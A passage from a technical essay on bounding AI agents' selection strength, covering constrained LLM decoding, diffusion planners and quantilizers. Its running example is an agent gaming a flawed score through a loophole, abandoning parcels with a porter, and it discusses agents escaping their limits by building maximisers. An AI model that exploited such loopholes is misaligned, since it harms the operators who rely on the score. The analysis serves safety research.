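the sum over actions of π(a) × s(a), plus H(π), minus log 200.

The last term is the same for every lottery, so the agent protects itself best by maximising its average score plus its entropy. The tilted lottery with β = 1 does this. If 10 of the hundred actions score 1 and the rest score 0, the tilted lottery guarantees about −0.5, whereas an agent that always takes the same successful action can guarantee only about −4.3, because the adversary concentrates the attack on that action.

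This protection reduces performance when nobody interferes with the scores. The tilted lottery picks a successful action only 23% of the time, so it averages 0.23, while the maximiser gets 1. The protection also works only if the adversary has to act before the draw, because an adversary who sees the chosen action can attack it directly. A loophole is similar to an attack on fixed behaviour if it affects few of the available actions, but a score that overrates half of them exceeds any small attack budget.

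Eysenbach and Levine's proofs cover sequences of decisions. Their guarantee for altered dynamics also requires positive rewards, because it uses the logarithm of the reward, and it adds a bonus for unpredictable next states as well as for varied actions. The objective is a lower bound on the reward under the worst permitted change. The mathematics determines which changes are permitted, and a designer has no assurance that the mistakes in a real reward model are among them.

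If the budget applies to the average of exp(Δ(a)) under the learned base distribution, the KL divergence from that distribution replaces the entropy. This protects the agent against large errors that are rare among ordinary actions, which is closer to what someone sampling from a learned model wants. In the courier's case, the loophole has the least protection because the porter plan, at 0.04, is more probable than any single ordinary route.

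### Deciding from a few samples

Sampling can also be worthwhile because thinking takes time. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask how many samples an agent should draw before it acts. Their agent draws possible states of the world from its posterior and takes the action that is best in the largest number of them. With two actions, an agent that draws a single state is probability matching. If the first action's chance of being right is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this agent is right 66.7% of the time on average. Three samples raise the figure to 70% and five to 71.4%, while an agent that always knows which action is more probable gets 75%. Guessing gets 50%, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement.

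Whether a second or third sample is worth drawing depends on how long sampling takes compared with acting. Suppose a right choice earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and acting takes five times as long as drawing a sample. An agent that draws one sample earns an average of a third of a point in six units of time, or 0.056 per unit. With three samples it earns 0.4 points in eight units, or 0.050 per unit. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best under these payoffs as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. Agents that stop sampling as soon as one action is far enough ahead draw about the same number of samples on average.

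The recommendation depends strongly on how serious mistakes are. In another example from Vul and colleagues, an agent has 100 seconds, acting and sampling take a second each, and a right answer pays a dollar while a wrong one costs nothing. The agent should guess every time, which earns 50 dollars on average, because sampling before each choice leaves time for only 50 choices and so earns at most 50 dollars. A robot that can hurt someone should not guess this way. People appear to adjust for the stakes. Across 25 studies of probability matching, Vul and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between how much a better choice would earn and how many samples people seemed to use, both on logarithmic scales. More options also call for more samples, and with 32 options the best number reached 75 when sampling was fast enough.

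These samples are guesses about the state of the world, and the agent still picks the action that does best across them. The result therefore supports approximate maximising, which becomes random choice only when the agent takes a single sample. In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) adds that the result justifies taking few samples only if the agent has to sample at all, since another kind of program might do better.

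Icard's simulations compare sampling with MAP selection more directly. Each agent saw a few objects, sorted them into categories and guessed a hidden feature of a new one. After every object, the MAP agent kept the most probable grouping, while another agent kept one grouping drawn at random in proportion to its probability. With three objects and three features, the MAP agent was right 60.1% of the time and the sampler 57.3%. When Icard changed a setting so that new objects were more likely to join existing categories, the sampler was right 62.8% of the time and the MAP agent 61.2%. Icard attributes this to the MAP agent always following misleading early evidence, which the sampler sometimes does not follow. An agent that kept ten sampled groupings was more accurate than both under either setting.

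With 30 objects, a simple program that looked up what it had seen before, and guessed when it had seen nothing similar, was right 65.4% of the time. It did almost as well as the MAP agent and better than the single-grouping sampler, which was right 62.5% of the time. This supports Icard's warning about comparing samplers only with one another.

### Stopping once an option is good enough

Simon's satisficer saves effort by searching less. If 100 of 1,000 options are acceptable and the agent can recognise them, it finds one after about ten random draws on average. To be certain which option is best, it must check all 1,000, unless it already knows something about how they rank. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent shopping on the internet, where a single query can return thousands of offers.

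Arumugam and colleagues consider an agent that has to learn which actions are good by trying them. In Thompson sampling, a standard method, the agent draws one plausible set of action values from its current beliefs, takes the best action in that draw, and updates its beliefs on the result. The agent keeps exploring as long as it is unsure which action is best, even if it already knows one that is nearly as good. Arumugam and colleagues instead let the agent aim for an action that takes less information to identify. In each situation, the agent looks for the probability distribution over actions that depends as little as possible on the unknown true values, while keeping the expected squared shortfall from the best action below a limit D.

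At D = 0 the agent pursues the best action, as in ordinary Thompson sampling. If D is very large, no action is bad enough to matter, so the agent learns nothing and picks uniformly at random. Values in between produce degrees of satisficing. In the researchers' experiments on small grid worlds, the method produced this range of behaviour. Where it was feasible to learn the best behaviour, the method could also do so more efficiently than the standard method.

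The saving comes from lowering the target, and the agent chooses at random only where it has judged the differences too small to be worth learning. The programmer sets the trade-off through a multiplier, also written β, which needs tuning for each problem. The method also requires more computation at every step. It measures the shortfall in reward, so it gives no protection when the reward is wrong.

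## How a system draws an action that meets its constraints

Exact methods for drawing an action from the posterior often need so much computation that they are too slow to use. Most working systems therefore draw from a distribution that only approximates the posterior.

### Discarding plans that fail

Rejection sampling draws a complete plan from the base distribution and checks it against the constraints. If the plan fails, the system discards it and draws another, until one passes. Each draw produces a particular permitted plan a with probability p(a), and some permitted plan with probability p(C). The plan that passes is therefore a with probability p(a) / p(C), which is exactly its posterior probability. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses rejection sampling as the reference for judging faster methods.

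The system needs 1 / p(C) draws on average. That is fewer than two for the courier, whose permitted plans have a total base probability of 0.64. If only one plan in a million meets the constraint, the system needs a million draws on average, which takes about 28 hours at ten plans a second. There is a 37% chance that the first million draws all fail.

This slowness has a safety benefit. If an engineer makes the agent give up and do nothing after N draws, its chance of carrying out a bad plan is at most N times the base probability of bad plans, because a bad plan would have to turn up in one of those draws. With N at 1,000 and a base probability of one in a billion, the chance is at most one in a million. Faster algorithms can reach very rare plans with little computation, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

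### Blocking forbidden tokens

A language model writes a plan one token at a time, so a system can intervene before the plan is complete. Token blocking assigns zero probability to every token that would immediately break the constraint, rescales the other probabilities, and draws the next token from those that remain. It needs only one run of the model, and commercial services use it to make language models produce data in a valid format.

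However, token blocking does not sample from the posterior. Suppose a model is equally likely to start a plan with either of two openings. The first leads to a valid ending 1% of the time and the second 99% of the time. Both can still lead to a valid ending, so token blocking allows both and picks the first 50% of the time. Under the posterior, the first opening has a probability of only

0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 1%.

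Token blocking can make a rare loophole common. Suppose the first opening takes the courier to the lobby, where nearly every continuation misses the deadline and the only permitted one is leaving the parcel with the porter. With token blocking, the courier abandons half of its parcels, whereas it would abandon one in a hundred if it sampled from the posterior.

To sample correctly, the system would have to choose each token v with a probability proportional to

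p(v | text so far) × P(valid ending | text so far, then v).

Token blocking replaces the second factor with 1 if a valid ending is still possible and 0 if it is not. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) also says that exact conditioning needs the model's probability of eventual success after each candidate token. Calculating it usually means adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible endings.

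The distortion can be large even in tiny examples. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers a model that gives equal probability to all 32 strings of five binary digits, with a grammar that permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. Token blocking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because it is equally likely to pick 0 or 1 as the first digit, and after a first 0 the grammar permits only 0s.

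Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, show the same problem in ordinary text. They asked a language model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Token blocking led to a sentence about the cost of a fixed "mortg", because "mortgage" breaks the rule only at its sixth letter.

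In general, let α₁, α₂ and so on be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at each step. Token blocking then produces a permitted text x with probability

p(x) / (α₁ × α₂ × …).

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that this divisor differs between texts, which changes the relative odds of the permitted texts. The odds rise most for texts where the model repeatedly gave high probability to forbidden continuations.

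Token blocking can also fail to meet the constraint. A model writing in JSON, a common data format, must close every brace it opens, but it can keep opening new ones until it runs out of tokens. Dang and colleagues tested this on requests that a language model sends to other software. Between 95.3% and 99.2% of the outputs met the constraint, depending on the format and on how many texts the system drew at once. Their remedy works backwards from the valid endings to find which partial texts can still reach one in the tokens that remain, and blocks everything else. All outputs then met the constraint, and generation was 10% slower than with no constraint, compared with 8% slower for ordinary token blocking.

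This stricter blocking still treats a beginning with one improbable valid ending the same as one with millions of probable valid endings, so the system still does not sample from the posterior. A plan can also be valid in form and still be bad. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that such guarantees cover what the decoder can emit, not whether the resulting program does the right thing.

### Importance weights and particle filtering

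Importance weights correct for drawing from the wrong distribution. If a system draws a permitted text x with probability q(x) but should draw it with probability proportional to p(x), it gives x the weight p(x) / q(x). For token blocking, the weight is α₁ × α₂ × …, which the system has already calculated while rescaling.

In the example with two openings, a thousand draws by token blocking produce about 500 texts with each opening. Each text with the first opening has a weight of 0.01, for a total of 5, and each text with the second has a weight of 0.99, for a total of 495. If the system then picks one of the thousand texts with probability proportional to its weight, it picks the first opening 5 / 500 = 1% of the time, as it should.

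The correction is partial when the system makes few draws. A system that draws one text has nothing to compare it with, so it still returns the first opening 50% of the time. With two draws the figure is 25.5%, and with ten it is about 1.4%.

Weighting complete texts also wastes computation, since the system finishes many texts that were already unlikely to succeed. Particle filtering applies the weights during writing instead. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) traces the method, which statisticians also call sequential Monte Carlo, to work on particle filters published in 1993. The system starts with a number of empty texts, called particles, and repeats three steps until all of them are complete:

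1. Extend each partial text by one token, using token blocking.
2. Multiply its weight by the total probability of the tokens that were permitted at that step, and by the result of any further check on the text.
3. Draw a new set of partial texts from the current set in proportion to their weights, then make all the weights equal.

Suppose five of ten particles begin with one opening and five with another. After weighting, the five with the first opening hold 1% of the total weight, so a new set of ten drawn by weight contains an average of 0.1 particles with that opening. The system then uses nearly all its remaining computation on the second opening.

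The third step, resampling, helps only if problems appear early in the text. If a text can break a constraint only in its last word, good and bad beginnings have the same weight until then, and every particle may fail at the end. Resampling also fills the set with copies of a few successful beginnings. Lew and colleagues reduce this duplication by extending each partial text in several ways and then choosing a set with no duplicates.

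The particles' final distribution approaches the posterior as their number grows, but a good approximation can take a very large number of particles. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, without resampling, the number of draws importance weighting needs for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the posterior and the distribution the system draws from. If the system draws from the base distribution, this divergence is log(1 / p(C)). Its exponential is 1 / p(C), which is the average number of draws rejection sampling needs for each action it accepts.

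A system that better predicts which beginnings will succeed therefore needs fewer particles. Dang and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. Their system calculates exactly how likely the simpler model is to reach a valid ending, and uses this probability to estimate the factor that token blocking leaves out. On database queries, this raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight particles. With a single particle it lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2%, because the weights cannot correct mistakes in the imitation when there is only one particle. It also made generation three to ten times slower, depending on the size of the simpler model.

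Particle filtering can restore the safety limit that rejection sampling had. The average weight, before any resetting, is an unbiased estimate of p(C). A designer could make the agent refuse to act when this estimate is very low, which would mean that the constraints had pushed the agent far from its ordinary behaviour. The estimate is noisy when there are few particles, so the limit would be approximate.

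### Steering language models with programs

Lew and colleagues turned this into a general tool for large language models, a software library called LLaMPPL. It runs particle filtering on probabilistic programs that draw their words from a language model. Vikash Mansinghka, whose doctoral thesis had come up in the LessWrong discussion of conditioning and sampling, co-wrote both this paper and the one by Loula and colleagues.

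The programs can express constraints other than forbidden words. One fills the gaps in a template sentence, and another looks for a continuation that is probable after both of two different prompts. Lew and colleagues estimated that the method takes about as much computation as beam search. They presented demonstrations and one comparison, on the task with two prompts. In that comparison, the particles approximated the posterior better when the system considered both prompts in drawing each word than when it drew from one and checked against the other. They did not measure whether the texts were more accurate or useful.

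Loula and colleagues did this on four tasks, using ten particles. They blocked tokens that would break the grammar and added checks that were too slow to run on every possible next token. The scores below are the proportion of correct answers, except for molecules, which are scored on a standard index of drug-likeness from 0 to 1.

| Task | Extra check during writing | Base model | Token blocking | Particle filtering with extra check |
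|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a planning problem's goal in formal code | Simulate the plan and compare the result with the goal | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Proposing drug-like molecules | Check that the partial formula is chemically valid | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Data-science programs in Python | Run the partial program and look for errors | 0.213 | not used | 0.407 |
| Database queries in SQL | Check that each column belongs to the right table | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

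Most of these large improvements come from the extra checks rather than from correcting the distortion. Adding importance weights to token blocking, with no extra check, raised the score for molecules to 0.228 and for database queries to 0.597, but did not significantly change the score for planning goals. Loula and colleagues describe these gains as modest and suggest that the distortion may be less severe in code than in ordinary prose. Resampling helped the system use its checks efficiently. On three of the four tasks, particle filtering did at least as well as weighting complete texts did with ten times as many particles.

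The Python result shows that an action can meet its constraints and still be unacceptable. The check removed programs that crashed, but about 59% of the programs were still wrong, because a program can run without crashing and give the wrong answer. An exact draw from the same posterior would have the same problem. A designer can replace the check with a learned reward model, but errors in the reward then affect every weight.

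Approximation adds a further risk, which matters most when bad actions are rare. Suppose the system's probability of any event differs from the posterior probability by at most δ. Its chance of a bad action is then at most the posterior probability plus δ. If δ is 0.01, the courier's chance of leaving the parcel with the porter could rise from 6.25% to as much as 7.25%. But if the posterior probability of a harmful action is 0.1%, the same δ allows the chance to reach 1.1%, eleven times as high.

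Pinsker's inequality bounds δ by the square root of half the KL divergence between the two distributions. To guarantee δ below 0.01 this way, the divergence must be below 0.0002. Loula and colleagues estimated the divergence on one representative problem from each task and found that methods which scored better were closer to the posterior. But their estimates contain an unknown constant, which cancels only when they compare methods on the same problem, so the estimates show which method is closer to the posterior but not how close it is.

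### Denoising a whole trajectory

Robots need plans made of positions and movements, and many systems produce these with diffusion models. Engineers add increasing amounts of random noise to recorded trajectories and train a neural network to predict the noise. To produce a new trajectory, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the predicted noise, usually adding a little fresh noise each time. The system works on the whole trajectory at once, so a requirement about the end of the plan can shape its beginning, which token blocking does not allow.

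Guidance steers this process towards a requirement y, such as "the red block ends up above the blue one". The network makes two predictions of the noise in a partly denoised trajectory x, one with the requirement, ε(x, y), and one without it, ε(x). The system then uses

ε(x) + ω × [ε(x, y) − ε(x)],

where ω sets the strength of guidance. At ω = 1 this is simply the prediction with the requirement. A larger ω exaggerates the difference that the requirement makes. At any one level of noise, this amounts to exponential tilting with β = ω, where the score is the logarithm of the probability that the trajectory meets the requirement. The final trajectories do not in general follow the tilted distribution, however, because tilting at each level of noise is not the same as tilting the finished trajectories.

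Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, used this method in Decision Diffuser. The system generates a sequence of future states, and a separate network computes the action that would lead from the current state to the next. The robot takes that action, observes the result and plans again. The system can also condition on a high reward instead of a constraint. When denoising, it adds less random noise than sampling from the model requires, which favours more probable trajectories. Its method therefore falls between sampling and MAP selection.

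One experiment used a simulated robot arm and four blocks. Ajay and colleagues trained the system on 10,000 expert demonstrations, each satisfying one constraint of the form "block i is higher than block j". They then tested it on single constraints and on combinations that no demonstration had shown, such as putting block i above block j and block j above block k. The system combines constraints by adding up the guidance for each one.

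| System | One constraint, stacking | One constraint, rearranging | Combined constraints, stacking | Combined constraints, rearranging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ and CQL (reinforcement learning) | 0% | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| Diffuser (earlier diffusion planner) | 45.6% | 58.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Decision Diffuser | 58.0% | 62.7% | 60.3% | 67.2% |

The system's success on combined constraints was impressive in 2022, because it had to build arrangements that were absent from its training data. But it failed about 40% of the time on single constraints, far more often than it would have with exact conditioning, because guidance makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

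Adding up the guidance is also an approximation, since it assumes that the constraints are statistically independent once the trajectory is known. Ajay and colleagues report that the method works even when that assumption doesn't strictly hold, provided that the constraints can be satisfied together. They also trained the system on separate demonstrations of a four-legged robot's running gaits, then asked for bounding and pacing at once. The robot alternated between them, spending about 60% of its time on one and 40% on the other. That may be a useful way to run, but no demonstration had both labels, so rejection sampling from the demonstrations would never have returned anything. Guidance always produces some trajectory, even if nothing satisfies the full request.

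### Hard constraints on robot plans

Later work has focused on enforcing the constraints. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) describes three methods that do this during denoising. Projection replaces the trajectory at each step with the nearest one that meets the constraints. The other two, primal-dual and augmented Lagrangian methods, add a penalty for violations and adjust it as denoising proceeds.

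Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) argue in *DiRecT* that projection at every step is too restrictive, because only the final trajectory has to avoid obstacles, and forcing the noisy versions to avoid them as well makes the plan worse. Their method estimates the finished trajectory from the current noisy one, finds a nearby trajectory that meets the constraints, and shifts the noisy version by a corresponding amount. The last step returns a trajectory that meets the constraints, as long as one exists and the solver finds it.

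The experiments tested six planners on two simulated mazes and a robot arm, with added obstacles that were absent from the training data. Each planner had 100 trials per setting, and the table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot broke none of the constraints.

| Planner | Maze, broad version | Maze, narrow version | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, without guidance | 0% | 0% | 6% |
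| Gradient guidance | 4% | 0% | 88% |
| Projection at every step | 22% | 78% | 77% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 8% | 0% | 22% |
| SafeDiffuser-RoS | 4% | 0% | 37% |
| DiRecT | 97% | 94% | 100% |

The unguided arm reached its target in 96% of trials but broke the constraints in 94%, so its skill at the task did not keep it clear of obstacles that the model had never seen. Guidance worked much better for the arm than in the mazes. Projection was fairly safe in the narrow maze, but its average task score there was 0.16, compared with 1.62 for DiRecT. But DiRecT took about 98 seconds to produce a plan in that maze, while the unguided planner took a third of a second.

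Even DiRecT's results need some caution. A robot can still hit something when its plan meets every constraint, because it does not follow the plan exactly. Giaretta and colleagues reduced this problem by adding an approximate model of the robot's movements to the constraints. A hundred trials without a violation are also compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

DiRecT repairs failing plans instead of discarding them as conditioning does, which changes how often each permitted plan is drawn. Suppose a model's paths pass an obstacle at sideways positions, measured to the right of the obstacle, that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of one metre, and the constraint requires passing at least one metre to the right. Conditioning discards 84% of the paths, and the rest pass at an average of about 1.5 metres. Moving each failing path to the nearest permitted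 one instead puts 84% of the paths at exactly one metre, where even a tiny error towards the obstacle breaks the constraint. DiRecT makes its corrections gradually, so the rest of the path can adapt, but it does not guarantee that the permitted plans keep their relative odds.

Other recent planners do not use a learned model of trajectories. *Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores* (2026) presents a planner that calculates the denoising steps from the geometry of the surroundings. The stated motivation is that learned diffusion planners need large collections of successful demonstrations and still do not guarantee that their plans meet the constraints. *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (2026) uses a model of how the robot moves, and denoising improves noisy trajectories until they score well on an objective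 function. Both methods start from random noise, but neither has a base distribution learned from what robots usually do. The argument that a random draw will probably resemble ordinary, well-tested behaviour therefore does not apply to them, and their safety depends on the constraints and objectives that an engineer has written down.

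## The middle position: selecting, but only within a limit

Conditioning and guidance both move an agent away from its base distribution, and neither sets a limit in advance on how far. A strict enough constraint makes a one-in-a-million plan certain. The middle position is to use the score to select plans, since an agent that ignored it would lose the useful information in it, but to cap how strong the selection can be. Most work on capped selection starts from the quantilizer.

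### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It ranks actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and draws one action at random from what it has kept. The fraction refers to probability, not to the number of actions, so a few common plans can take up as much of it as thousands of rare ones. The chance that a quantilizer takes action a is

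Q(a) = p(a) / q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 if it is not.

An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it takes the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under the base distribution.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Then

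the sum over actions of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × the sum over actions of p(a) × h(a),

so the expected harm rises at most 1/q-fold. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most a hundred times as high. The score does not appear in the inequality. The bound therefore covers harms that nobody thought of, however badly somebody designed the score.

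*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will very probably get a good apple, even without trusting any particular one. If the heap has 1,000 apples and q is 0.1, the chance of picking the rotten one is at most 1 in 100.

The courier robot shows what happens when the harmful plan is not so rare. Suppose its score is again the number of minutes between noon and when it closes the job, so that the porter plan ranks first, followed by the ordinary routes, the late routes, and staying put.

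| q | Leaves the parcel with the porter | Takes an ordinary on-time route | Arrives late or stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.64 | 6.25% | 93.75% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.64 helps, because the robot stops arriving late or staying put. Lowering it further removes slower ordinary routes, so the porter plan makes up a larger share of what remains. The average score still rises with each cut in the table, so an engineer who looked only at the score would see steady improvement until the robot delivered nothing. *Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases the risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

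To set q safely, an engineer has to know roughly how much harm the base distribution causes. If actions drawn from it cause an accident once in a million times and the operator will accept one in ten thousand, q can go down to 0.01. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate that harm, choose the acceptable risk, or obtain a trusted base distribution.

### Why cap the multiplier?

A cap on how much more likely each action can become may look arbitrary, but it follows from assuming very little about the harm. Suppose the designer knows only that the expected harm under the base distribution is at most k. All of it could come from one action a, which would then do harm k / p(a) whenever the agent took it. A lottery π that takes this action with probability π(a) has an expected harm of

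k × π(a) / p(a).

The worst case for the lottery is therefore k times its largest ratio of new probability to base probability. Capping that ratio at 1/q caps the worst case at k/q. To get the highest average score under the cap, the agent gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until it has assigned all the probability. The result is the quantilizer, so no other lottery with the same worst case has a higher average score.

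This reasoning can lead to strange comparisons. Always taking the same well-tested route, which has a base probability of 0.01, gives a ratio of 100, while always leaving the parcel with the porter gives a ratio of only 25. The worst-case guarantee is therefore four times weaker for the courier that always takes the tested route, even though it delivers every parcel, because a designer who knows nothing about individual plans can't rule out that this route is the harmful one.

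An agent with more information should be able to do better than a quantilizer. In an online discussion of why quantilizers don't also discard the very top of the ranking, one researcher explained that discarding it can be best if the score becomes unreliable quickly enough as it rises. The researcher added that an agent that knew the distributions of the true values and the errors could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there, with no randomness. However, small mistakes about those distributions can change the calculated percentile a lot.

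Another variant keeps every action whose score is within some margin of the best score. This excludes mediocre actions even when good ones are rare. But it gives up the bound, because the actions within the margin might make up a tenth of the base distribution or a billionth of it, and they might all be loopholes.

The agent might also escape its own limit. An agent asked only for a good enough result may build a maximiser to get it, since maximising is an effective way to satisfice. MIRI points out that a quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution makes handing decisions to a maximiser very unusual. If one in a billion actions in the base distribution does so, a 1% quantilizer does it at most once in ten million actions. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer still has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points can be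 true, because the bound limits how often the agent changes its design for the worse but doesn't give it a reason to keep the design. The protection would also be weak if the base distribution came from the work of software engineers, who often build optimising programs.

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of work on the idea, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Taylor showed that it does badly in repeated games. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) adapts it to decisions with many steps, where the cap on a single step is not enough.

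### Other methods with the same cap

Conditioning obeys the quantilizer's bound with p(C) in place of q, since it multiplies the probability of every permitted action by 1 / p(C). The logarithm of this multiplier is the same for every permitted action, so the KL divergence of the posterior from the base distribution is its common value:

ln(1 / p(C)).

For the courier, p(C) is 0.64, so conditioning raises expected harm by at most a factor of 1.56, and the divergence is 0.45. If only one plan in a million meets the constraint, the factor can be as high as a million, and the divergence is 13.8. A quantilizer conditions on a plan scoring in the top fraction q, so the score needed depends on how the other plans score. Ordinary conditioning fixes the standard in advance, so the designer may not know how strong the selection is until the agent has tried to meet that standard.

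Best-of-n draws n actions from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. It can only choose an action it has drawn, and the chance of drawing action a at least once is at most n × p(a). Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of any action, and the expected harm, by at most n.

Best-of-10 and a 10% quantilizer therefore have the same maximum multiplier, ten, but the quantilizer selects more strongly. If there are many actions and no ties, best-of-10's output is on average at the 91st percentile of the base distribution, and the quantilizer's is at the 95th. A system can approximate the quantilizer more closely by drawing 1,000 outputs and picking one at random from the best 100. An action a is drawn 1,000 × p(a) times on average, and each copy that makes the best 100 has a 1% chance of being picked, so the multiplier is still at most ten.

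A designer can also limit the KL divergence itself. The best lottery under this limit is again an exponential tilting, with β set by how much divergence the designer allows. But the limit protects much less against rare disasters, because it restricts the average logarithm of the multiplier instead of the largest multiplier.

Suppose a disastrous action has a base probability of one in a million, and a faulty score gives it 1 and everything else 0. A 10% quantilizer has a divergence of at most 2.3 and takes this action at most once in 100,000 decisions. An agent that maximises its average score under the same limit on divergence can take it about 20% of the time, which is 200,000 times the base probability. Divergence averages the logarithm of this multiplier, and the logarithm of 200,000 is only about 12, so taking the action 20% of the time adds about as much divergence as always choosing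 actions that have become ten times as likely. Tilting does cap the multiplier if the scores have a limited range. With scores between 0 and 1, no action becomes more than exp(β) times as likely.

### How much selection error remains

The optimiser's curse affects a quantilizer too. In the earlier example of equally good options with standard normal errors, a quantilizer that chooses among very many equally probable options overrates its choice on average by

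φ(z) / q,

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. At q = 0.1 this is about 1.75 standard deviations. With small sets the figure is a little lower, at 1.54 for ten options (where the top 10% is a single option) and 1.73 for a hundred. It then levels off, while the maximiser's overestimate continues to grow:

| Number of options | Maximiser overrates its choice by | 10% quantilizer overrates its choice by |
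|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000 | about 4.9 | 1.75 |

The quantilizer's selection error therefore has a ceiling, but the ceiling is fairly high and rises as the quantilizer gets stricter. At q = 0.01, it is about 2.67.

The cap matters more when the agent knows some options better than others. The courier, for example, has one tested route, correctly valued at 1, and a hundred untested routes worth 0 whose estimates have unit errors. The base distribution gives the tested route 90%. If the untested routes share the other 10% equally, the roughly 16 that look better than the tested one have about 1.6% of the base distribution between them. A 10% quantilizer keeps all of these and fills the rest of its top 10% with the tested route, so it takes an untested route about 16% of the time and gets 0.84 on average. Plain sampling gets 0.9, and the maximiser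 gets almost nothing. A 1% quantilizer does nearly as badly as the maximiser because the overrated routes usually fill its whole top 1%.

### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilizing is better than imitating the demonstrations or maximising the score. Carey splits an agent's true performance into two parts,

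U*(a) = U(a) + I(a),

where U is the explicit reward that the designer has written down and I is the implicit reward, meaning everything the designer cares about but left out. The agent doesn't know I. It has only demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution, and an assurance that the average implicit reward across them is at least −k. A designer may forget to mention something, in other words, as long as the demonstrators mostly respect it.

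The agent then looks for the lottery that does best under the worst implicit reward consistent with that assurance. In Carey's theorems, the answer depends on what else the designer knows. In the table, c is a positive number the designer supplies.

| Limit on the implicit reward | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilize, with a suitable q | Average explicit reward of the quantilizer − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
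| Never below −c | Maximise or imitate, whichever guarantees more | Highest explicit reward − c, or average explicit reward of the demonstrations − k |
| None | Imitate | Average explicit reward of the demonstrations − k |

Quantilizing needs an upper limit on hidden benefits, because large ones could conceal large hidden harms. Suppose the demonstrators often take one very harmful action and make up for it with a very beneficial one, and the explicit reward overlooks both effects. Their average looks acceptable, but an agent that selects by explicit reward may keep the harmful action and drop the beneficial one. With no limits on hidden benefits or harms, any departure from the demonstrations can go wrong this way, since it means taking some action more often and another less often. But if hidden losses cannot exceed c, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can lose at most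 c, and a partial departure has no advantage in the worst case.

The courier fits the first row of the table. Let the explicit reward be 1 for meeting the constraints as written and 0 otherwise, and let the implicit reward be −1 for leaving the parcel with the porter and 0 otherwise. The implicit reward is never positive, so c can be zero, and k is 0.04. Imitation guarantees 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60. A quantilizer with q = 0.64 guarantees

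1 − 0.04 / 0.64 = 0.9375,

and no other value of q guarantees as much. A 10% quantilizer guarantees only 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, no better than imitation. Since the top 64% are exactly the plans that meet the constraints, the best quantilizer here is the one that samples from the posterior. The engineer needs to know that hidden losses average at most 0.04 in the logs, but doesn't need to know that the porter causes them.

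Lowering q is worthwhile only while the average explicit reward rises faster than k/q. If all actions have about the same explicit reward, the agent should imitate. If even its best guarantee is worse than doing nothing, it should do nothing.

### Why a fixed action has no guarantee

Carey argues that when choices are continuous, such as the exact force to apply at a joint, an agent that always takes one fixed action has no guarantee when hidden losses are unlimited. Any single value has a base probability of zero, so the implicit reward could include an unlimited loss at that value without changing the average across the demonstrations. This applies to an agent that maximises the score, one that takes the peak of the posterior, and one that picks the action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. Carey stresses the last case, and many methods that mix imitation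 with optimisation use such a weighted sum.

The result is correct but rather artificial, because it needs a disaster at exactly one value while values very close to it are harmless. Physical harms usually cover a range, and if a disastrous range has a base probability above zero, the demonstrations limit how bad it can be. A designer who can assume that similar actions do similar harm could therefore recover some guarantee for a fixed action in a region the demonstrators often entered, though a fixed action in a region they almost never entered would still have very little protection.

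### Carey's three experiments

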